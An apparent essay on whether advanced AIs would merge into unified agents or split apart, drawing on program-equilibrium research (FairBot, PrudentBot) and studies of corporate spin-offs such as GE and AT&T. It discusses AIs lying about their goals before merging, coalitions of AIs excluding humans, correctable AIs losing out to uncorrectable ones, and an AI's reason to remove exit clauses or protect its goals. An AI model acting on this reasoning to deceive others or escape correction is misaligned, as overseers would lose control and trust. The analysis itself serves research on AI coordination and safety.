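The bet on the weather also leaves A and B worse off overall. Whether or not it rains, one gets a cake worth 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas half a cake each would have been worth 40 in total. They both like the plan only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance of rain. Critch assumes the two sides know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He adds that if B had seen evidence that A hadn't, A might give up some weight in return for the information. AIs that could share all their evidence might settle most disagreements before merging, leaving them little reason to bet.

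### Programs that read each other

Even a fair agreement is useless if either side can break it. Dai imagines two countries that both know the stronger would have a 90 per cent chance of conquering the weaker in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die with the same odds instead. But if the stronger country lost the roll, it could still go to war. The weaker country's overall chance of being conquered would rise to 99 per cent (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9), so it has no reason to agree to the roll.

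Programs might trust each other more easily because they can read each other's code. Researchers study this possibility with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses these payoffs.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
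| A defects | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each instead of 3. Suppose instead that each player submits a program to play the game, and each program can read the other before choosing. One such program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, they get 3 each, and a player who switched to a different program would get at most 1. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of stable pair a program equilibrium. Oesterheld traces the program described here back to the 1980s.

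A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would make the two programs defect, even though comments don't affect what a program does. A more flexible program could run the other one to see what it would do, but if the other program did the same, neither would ever finish.

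Oesterheld's solution is a program that sometimes cooperates without running the other program, for example 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, each runs the other in turn until one cooperates without a further run, which takes ten steps on average. Each earlier run then copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defected against this one would get 4 in 10 per cent of games and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.3, compared with 3 if it always cooperated.

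*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can also prove the statement.

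*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies Löb's theorem to the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If the statement has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The formal system can prove this implication from FairBot's code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove the statement itself, so both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

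FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Oesterheld showed that FairBot, a slightly modified PrudentBot and his own program all cooperate with one another. So AIs from different developers would not need identical code, or even the same method of checking, to cooperate.

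These programs cooperate without merging, so each player gets the benefit of cooperating while keeping its own goals. As with firms, fully binding promises could take the place of a merger. If AIs could read each other well enough to verify a successor, they might also be able to rely on treaties, which would remove one of the main reasons to merge. A merger could still save them from rechecking each other whenever one changed.

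### Can one AI read another's goals?

FairBot is only a few lines long, whereas a neural network has a huge number of weights that are hard to interpret. One critic compares AIs reading each other's weights to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. You can see from a scan which parts of someone's brain are active, but not whether they will keep a promise. An AI could write a short, readable program to carry out a particular deal on its behalf, but the other side couldn't learn from that program what the AI itself would do next.

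Combining goals is difficult for the same reason. A weighted sum needs two utility functions, and a neural network may not contain one that anybody can identify. Dai replies that AIs might not need to write their utility functions down, because they could find the parts of their networks that judge outcomes and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs.

Merging this way wouldn't work if an AI's goals were too mixed up with its other abilities, as Hanson suspected the values of brain emulations would be. Dai doubts that such mixing would protect AIs from competition. He argues that other AIs could be almost as intelligent with goals separate from their abilities, and would win because they could merge. But today's leading language models don't have this separation, so they provide no evidence that an AI with it could keep up with them.

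Dai also makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on utility functions. AI developers can try many more kinds of mind than biological evolution did, and some of those minds should be much better at coordinating than humans. One reader objected that in nature, selfish individuals can often enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some way of ensuring that both sides take part, so this argument also depends on verification.

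An AI might also lie about its goals before a merger. In the example with three outcomes, B could claim that its favourite was worth 15 instead of 10. With equal weights, that outcome would have a weighted sum of 7.5 and beat the compromise at 7, so B would get 10 instead of 7. If A told the same lie, the two extremes would tie at 7.5. A successor that chose between them at random would give each AI an expected score of 5, less than the 7 each would get if neither lied.

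### Building the successor together

Dai's main answer to the verification problem is "secure joint construction", an idea he credits to Tim Freeman. An AI may be unable to prove what code it is running, but it can agree to be replaced by a new AI that the other side has watched being built. A merger could have four steps.

1. A and B agree on the successor's code.
2. They build the successor in a place they both monitor, so each can see that it runs this code.
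3. They transfer their resources to it.
4. They shut themselves down.

A and B could transfer their resources to the successor gradually to make cheating less tempting. If each handed over 1 per cent at a time, neither would ever be much more exposed than the other. An AI that stopped just before the end would face a successor that already controlled almost everything.

The procedure lets A and B verify which code the successor runs, but if that code is a neural network, they can't verify what it will do. Ngo therefore thinks the procedure solves the problem only if the code contains an explicit utility function. Even then, he argues, an AI might gain by lying and then making the lie true. For example, it could claim that it gets very angry without cake and demand a larger share. It could then use the procedure to replace itself with an AI that really did get angry, so that it seemed to have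 been honest.

Dai suggested that each side could instead judge the other's real goals from its history, such as records of how it was trained. Ngo doubts this would be reliable. An AI trying to detect deception would face another AI using just as much intelligence to deceive it, and a real change of goals can look the same as getting better at hiding the old ones.

Dai's 2008 message raised the problem of who could act as a trusted third party when only two groups remained. Joint construction may solve this, because A and B would watch the construction themselves and wouldn't need anyone else to confirm the result. But they would still have to trust their sensors and the successor's computer chips. If B had made the chips, A would need some way to check them for hidden functions. Shulman's joint monitoring teams would have the same difficulty.

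Ngo also thinks that agents will often refuse to put one decision-maker in charge, even if doing so would be efficient. He compares this to a marriage in which one spouse makes every choice, taking the other's wishes into account. The couple might avoid inconsistent decisions, but the other spouse would have to trust the decision-maker to keep considering their wishes. Ngo expects agents to look for procedures that work without trust, such as having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece. Members of a group that worked this way could coordinate closely while keeping their own goals and some power to protect them.

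### What engineers call merging

When AI engineers merge models by averaging their weights, they usually start with versions of the same model that they have retrained for different tasks, hoping the result will be good at all of them.

Averaging two models' weights doesn't average their goals. For example, a tiny network might calculate the value of paying an honest insurance claim by multiplying two of its weights. If both weights are 2 in one model and −2 in the other, each model values the payment at 4. The averaged weights are both 0, so the merged model gives the payment no value, even though the originals agreed. Versions of one model are usually similar enough to avoid such an extreme result, but there is still no reason to expect averaging their weights to produce a fair compromise between their goals.

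The models don't negotiate or consent to the merger either. A developer might mix them 70 to 30 because that ratio did best on a test, regardless of what either model would have accepted. The original files still exist afterwards, so the developer can keep running both models alongside the merged one. Weight averaging is therefore better evidence of what one owner can do with its models than of whether AIs with different owners could agree to unite.

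### Laws and human correction

Hanson compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people may have few skills to offer, so they mostly need a country that respects their property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots kept the peace with us using the same laws they used among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that AIs that could merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so trying to preserve today's legal institutions for them would probably be futile.

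Critics expect the ability to coordinate to improve gradually and to differ between AIs, in which case people might notice power becoming more concentrated and have time to respond. Some also argue that a group that coordinates unusually well wouldn't necessarily overthrow the legal system, because even the powerful usually lose less by working within the law than by fighting. But agreements among the powerful don't always protect everyone else. European states competed with each other and still divided most of Africa between them. AIs could likewise leave humans out of their agreements without merging.

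Dai's other concern is about AIs that accept human correction. Suppose A's developers can shut down or change A and any successor it helps create, while B accepts no such control. If the two merged on those terms, A's developers could switch off an AI that was also pursuing B's goals. B would probably refuse to merge unless A's developers gave up their control. Two AIs that both accepted correction could have the same problem if they answered to different people. If merging brought large advantages, AIs that accepted correction might be unable to compete with those that didn't. Dai concluded that safety methods meant to keep an AI competitive must also preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

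Some developers might prefer an AI that couldn't merge without their permission. This restriction would put them at little disadvantage if merging brought little benefit, or if their rivals had the same restriction.

Humans could also come under pressure to change. Dai worries that if agents with explicit utility functions can merge easily, others will want to become like them, either to join the winning coalition or to defend themselves against it. People might then commit to simplified versions of their values before they understood what they wanted. Ngo sees a similar problem in politics. If a small council controlled the most powerful AI, a dictatorship could join if its dictator got a seat. This would be harder for a democracy, because its citizens might not want their current leader to have so much power.

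## Why do firms split up, and would a unified AI do the same?

AIs that agreed to merge might not stay merged. Companies often part with businesses, including many they bought, and some of their reasons might apply to a unified AI.

A company can part with a business in several ways. In a sale, another company or an investment fund buys it. In a spin-off, the business becomes independent but at first has the same shareholders as its parent. In a forced breakup, a court or regulator makes the company divide. Emilie Feldman, who studies these decisions at the Wharton business school, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Divestitures Can Actually Create Value* that sales account for about 95 per cent of divestitures and spin-offs for only 2 to 3 per cent. But spin-offs are a closer parallel to fragmentation, because one independent firm becomes two, while a division that another company buys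 only changes owners.

### What happens after a spin-off

Investors usually welcome spin-offs. In *Value Creation Through Spin-Offs*, Veld and Veld-Merkoulova (2008) combined 26 studies and found that the parent's shares rose an average of 3 per cent more than expected around the announcement. The gain was about 1.3 percentage points larger when the parent and the spun-off business were in different industries.

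Daley, Mehrotra and Sivakumar (1997), in *Corporate focus and value creation*, studied 85 American spin-offs from 1975 to 1991, excluding any made to save tax or escape regulation. In the 60 that separated businesses in different industries, the parent's shares gained 4.3 per cent over two days. In the other 25, the gain was 1.4 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Veld and Veld-Merkoulova (2004), in *Do spin-offs really create value?*, found a similar gap in Europe, with gains of 3.57 per cent for spin-offs that narrowed the company's range of industries and 0.76 per cent for the rest.

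Daley and colleagues also compared the original company's profitability in the year before the spin-off with the combined profitability of the parent and the spun-off business in the year after. When the businesses were unrelated, operating profit as a share of assets typically rose by 3 percentage points. When they were related, it didn't change. The improvement came from the parent, not the spun-off business, which suggests that managers ran their main business better once they no longer had to run an unrelated one. If better pay schemes for the spun-off business's managers had been the cause, that business should have improved.

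Desai and Jain (1999), in *Firm performance and focus*, studied 155 spin-offs from the same period and also found larger gains when the company became more focused. But they found that companies tend to spin off related businesses when those businesses are doing badly, which could explain part of the difference in gains between related and unrelated spin-offs.

It is much less clear whether the gains last. Cusatis, Miles and Woolridge (1993), in *Restructuring Through Spinoffs*, reported that both parents and spun-off companies did better than similar firms for up to three years. Newspapers and magazines began recommending spin-offs as investments. McConnell, Ozbilgin and Wahal (2001), in *Spin-offs, Ex Ante*, then checked how an investor following this advice would have done over the next seven years. The table compares average three-year returns with those of similar firms.

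| Spin-offs | Parents | Spun-off companies |
|---|---|---|
| 146 from 1965 to 1988 (Cusatis and colleagues) | +18.1% | +33.6% |
| 96 from 1989 to 1995 (McConnell and colleagues) | +5.1% | −20.9% |

Over two years, the parents in the later sample did 9.3 per cent worse on average than similar firms if Republic Industries is excluded. Including it changes the average to 19.2 per cent better, because it beat its match by 2,272 per cent. Nazir and Chisti (2023), in *Corporate Spin-Offs and Shareholders’ Wealth*, reviewed 89 studies and concluded that the gain at the announcement is well established but the evidence on later returns is inconclusive.

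Other companies took over an unusually large number of both the parents and the spun-off businesses in the earlier sample. According to Nazir and Chisti, the pairs that avoided takeovers showed no significant gain. Spin-offs can therefore be a step towards joining a better partner. A group of AIs might likewise break up and then regroup, without the number of independent agents rising for long.

### Are conglomerates worth less than their parts?

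If unrelated businesses do better apart, companies that own many of them should be worth less than the sum of their parts. In 1994 the economists Larry Lang and René Stulz found that diversified American firms had lower stock market values, relative to their assets, than specialised ones. *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (Berger and Ofek, 1995) estimated the gap by valuing each division as if it were a separate company.

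Suppose a company sells $100 million of cereal and $50 million of garden tools a year. If specialised cereal makers are typically worth 1.5 times their annual sales and toolmakers are worth the same as theirs, the two divisions should be worth $150 million and $50 million. If the stock market values the whole company at only $172 million instead of $200 million, the discount is 14 per cent. Berger and Ofek found an average discount of 13 to 15 per cent from 1986 to 1991, and a smaller one when the divisions were in related industries.

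This conglomerate discount doesn't prove that combining businesses destroys value, because weak firms may be more likely to diversify. José Campa and Simi Kedia argued in 2002 that the discount shrinks, and sometimes becomes a premium, once you account for the characteristics that lead firms to diversify. Villalonga (2004) compared diversifying firms with specialised ones that had been about equally likely to diversify, and the discount disappeared.

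The companies that conglomerates buy may also already be valued below their peers. Suppose a firm worth $100 million, which is normal for its industry, buys a company for $40 million when similar companies are worth $50 million. The combined firm is worth $140 million, but Berger and Ofek's method gives an expected value of $150 million, so the firm would have a discount of about 7 per cent even though the purchase destroyed no value. Graham, Lemmon and Wolf, in *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, found this pattern in real acquisitions. Villalonga reports that this pattern explains half or more of the discount.

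The diversification discount may come from faulty measurement. In a second paper from 2004, Villalonga replaced the divisions that companies define for their own accounts with more consistent census data, and found that diversified firms had a premium. Hund, Monk and Tice (2024) point out in *The Berger–Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching* that Berger and Ofek's method compares large, old conglomerates with small, young specialists. Since older and larger firms are usually worth less per dollar of sales, the method produces a discount whether or not diversification lowers a firm's value.

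Some evidence of harm survives these criticisms. Changes in a company's industries can make its businesses more different from one another, even if its managers do nothing. *Does diversification destroy value?* uses such changes to separate the effect of diversity from the effect of which firms choose to diversify, and finds that greater diversity lowers a firm's value. Some combinations therefore probably waste money, although the average discount is a poor measure of what diversification costs.

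### How divisions waste each other's money

A specialised company has to persuade investors to pay for its projects, while a division of a conglomerate gets its money from head office. Head office can move profits from one business to another, an arrangement economists call an internal capital market. It knows more about its divisions than outside investors do, which should help it invest well, but it can still divide the money badly. Suppose it has $100 million to invest, and a strong division would earn 20 per cent on it while a weak one would earn 5 per cent. Giving it all to the strong division would earn $20 million, but splitting it evenly would earn $12.5 million.

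Two theories published in 2000 explain why head office might split the investment budget anyway. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's model, division managers can spend time strengthening their bargaining position, for example by looking for other jobs. The manager of a weak division gives up less by doing this, because her time there produces less. The chief executive therefore has to offer her something to stay and concentrate on her work. He would rather give her a larger investment budget than a cash bonus, because shareholders bear the waste from the larger budget, while the bonus would come from funds he could use for his own aims.

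In the model by Raghuram Rajan, Henri Servaes and Luigi Zingales, a division may turn down the project that is best for the whole company, because other divisions would share the proceeds, and pick a less productive one whose proceeds it can keep. This becomes more tempting as divisions grow more unequal, so head office may move money to the weaker ones to make cooperation more attractive. Rajan and his colleagues found that in companies with more varied divisions, divisions with poor prospects received more money.

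Berger and Ofek also found that cross-subsidies and excessive investment contributed to the discount. In another example, American oil companies cut investment in their other businesses when the oil price collapsed in 1986, although those businesses' prospects often had little to do with oil. It is harder to show that splitting up solves the problem. Several studies report that companies invest more sensibly after a spin-off, but Nazir and Chisti note that a later study attributes this apparent improvement to measurement errors.

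Conglomerates may also be hard for outsiders to value, because a single share price shows little about how each division is doing. If this were a major reason for the gains, the companies that outsiders understand least should gain the most, but Veld and Veld-Merkoulova found no significant difference after controlling for other factors. The explanation best supported by evidence from spin-offs is that managers do better with fewer unrelated businesses to run.

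### General Electric and AT&T

General Electric (GE) was once the most valuable company in the United States, with businesses ranging from jet engines to television and consumer loans. By 2021 it had sold many of them after years of poor results. That November it announced that it would split the rest into three companies, at an expected cost of about $2 billion. GE HealthCare became independent in January 2023. The energy business, GE Vernova, followed in April 2024, and what remained became GE Aerospace. GE's shareholders received shares in both new companies.

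Feldman cites GE as an example of a split that lets each business concentrate on its own field. By the end of 2024, GE Vernova's share price had more than doubled, while GE HealthCare's had risen by less than the wider American market since its separation. The split doesn't account for all of Vernova's gain, since demand for its gas turbines and electrical equipment was also rising sharply, partly because of new data centres.

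AT&T split up under legal pressure from the US government. It owned most of the country's local telephone lines, which rival long-distance companies needed to reach their customers. In 1974 the government sued, accusing AT&T of using those lines and its other businesses to shut out competitors. They settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its 22 local companies, which were grouped into seven regional ones. AT&T kept its long-distance business, equipment factories and most of its research laboratories.

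Competition increased, as the government had hoped. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to under 60 per cent ten years later. Long-distance prices also fell, though partly because regulators moved some of the cost of local lines from call charges to monthly bills.

But the separation didn't last. One of the seven regional companies, Southwestern Bell, bought two of the others. In 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its name, and a year later it bought another regional company. By then the original seven had become three. Companies can still have reasons to merge after a breakup puts them under separate control.

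### The same pressures inside an AI

A unified AI would also have to divide resources among different kinds of work. Suppose one part designs computer chips, another runs farms, and both need more computing power. If each aims for the best result for the whole, neither gains by exaggerating what it could do with more. But if training has rewarded each part for its own results, each has a reason to lobby, as division managers do.

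Lobbying would matter less if the parts had no bargaining power. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, the chief executive gives in because a manager can leave or neglect her work. A unified AI could copy a part, test what it does with more computing power, and replace it if it had exaggerated. This wouldn't work as well if a part had learned things that the rest of the system couldn't check or reproduce. The argument about internal capital markets therefore applies only to an AI that is already partly fragmented, with parts that have separate goals and are hard to replace.

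An AI may not need to split up to gain focus either. A human chief executive can't give full attention to jet engines and hospital scanners at once, but an AI could run one copy for each. Teams of current AI agents lose a lot of effort to coordination, which is a reason to let copies with unrelated jobs work mostly on their own, and they can do that while keeping the same goals.

Unity might also reduce variety, since Hanson expects a group of close copies to lose some of the benefits of specialisation. A unified AI could keep several different versions of itself and give them rival projects, much as a company might fund competing research teams. But it would need to judge the results fairly, and a mistake in its measure of success could affect every project. Independent firms with different customers are less likely to share one mistake. This is probably the best efficiency argument for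 splitting up a unified AI, but the AI would have to recognise the problem before acting on it.

Splitting up could harm an AI less than it harms a company. Feldman says that shared staff and services are hard to separate, and that after an average divestiture a company's sales fall by about a quarter while its "cost structure" grows by about 20 per cent. Two halves of an AI could each take a complete copy of the weights and keep all the skills stored in them, though they would still have to divide the hardware.

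Outsiders could also push a unified AI to split. Investors who found its business hard to value might demand higher returns, but this would have little effect on an AI that no longer needed their money. A government could order an AI company to divide, as the US government did with AT&T. AT&T's successors had different managers and divided up telephone lines that nobody could copy, whereas both halves of an AI company could keep the same model. They might then coordinate without a merger that regulators could block. To create competitors, regulators might have to require separate training as well as separate ownership, and limit communication between the two companies.

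### Who would stand above the AI?

Shareholders can gain from a split even if the managers of the original company lose power. Suppose an investor owns 1 per cent of a company worth $100 billion. If it splits into companies worth $60 billion and $43 billion, her holding rises from $1 billion to $1.03 billion. She doesn't mind if the two companies later compete for some customers, provided their total value is higher, but the chief executive might strongly object to running a smaller company.

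Veld and Veld-Merkoulova ask why so many conglomerates remain in one piece if investors respond so well to spin-offs. One possible answer is that managers resist breakups because they like running large companies. Shareholders can sometimes overrule them by voting out directors or selling to a buyer who will break the company up. In AT&T's case, the government overruled them.

While people still controlled a unified AI, the company that owned it could be in a position similar to the investor's. It could split the AI into two agents with different goals and profit from both, perhaps to get a second opinion on important decisions or to make one agent check the other. A government might split the AI to prevent too much power from collecting in one place. An AI powerful enough to ignore both its owner and the government would be like a company whose managers had no shareholders, courts or regulators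 above them.

If the AIs that merged into a unified AI shut themselves down, they couldn't push for it to split later. Before shutting down, they could write an exit clause into its code that required it to divide its resources again under certain conditions. A company's exit clause works because a court can enforce it. If nobody could enforce the unified AI's clause, it would work only if the AI was built to follow it even when staying whole would serve its other goals better. Otherwise the AI would have reason to remove the clause or avoid triggering it.

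### Delegation or fragmentation?

A unified AI with nobody above it would judge a split by its own goals, so much would depend on whether the new part shared them. Handing work to a part that pursues the same goals is delegation, however independently the part acts. If the part has rival goals, the AI has fragmented.

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, each of which produces one unit of something it values. It gives half to a new part, and the split makes both halves *m* times as productive. Let *s* be the value to the original AI of a unit of the new part's output, compared with a unit of its own. Before the split, the AI gets 100. Afterwards it gets 50*m* from its own half and 50*ms* from the other. As long as *s* is above −1, it gains from the split only if

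*m* > 2 / (1 + *s*)

| Value to the AI of the new part's output (*s*) | How much more productive the split must make both halves |
|---|---|
| 1 (same goals) | Any increase |
| 0.8 (mostly shared goals) | More than 11% |
| 0 (unrelated goals) | More than 100% |
| −0.5 (conflicting goals) | More than 300% |

The first row describes the investor with shares in both companies, because a dollar from either is worth the same to her. A 3 per cent gain is enough for her to favour a split. For the AI, a 3 per cent gain in productivity would be enough only if it valued the new part's output at least 94 per cent as much as its own. So even if splitting up makes firms more valuable, an AI usually wouldn't create a part with different goals for the same gain.

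This is an example of a general argument made by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in 2008 and later developed by Bostrom, who calls it goal-content integrity. An agent chooses between plans by judging how well each would achieve its present goals. Suppose an AI wants to cure diseases and considers creating a successor that wants to build stadiums. The AI would judge that plan only by how many diseases get cured, however well the successor achieved its own goal. Whatever an AI's goals are, it will usually achieve them better if powerful future agents share them. It therefore has a reason to prevent fragmentation into agents with different goals, but that reason doesn't apply to delegating work to agents that share its goals.

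The argument has some exceptions. An AI might give a rival half its resources if it would otherwise be more likely than not to lose them all. It might also value variety for its own sake, or have goals that conflict with each other. The argument applies only to agents that choose consistently in pursuit of stable goals, which current language models often don't do.

A unified AI may also fail to prevent fragmentation even when it has a reason to. Suppose it sends a part of itself to run a mine in a distant solar system, where messages take ten years each way. The part has to make its own decisions, so it needs to learn from what it finds there, and its goals may drift as it learns. By the time the AI receives a sign of the change, the part will have had ten years to build for its own purposes, and any correction will take another ten to arrive. The AI could send a simpler part that learns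 less, but then the mine may fail.
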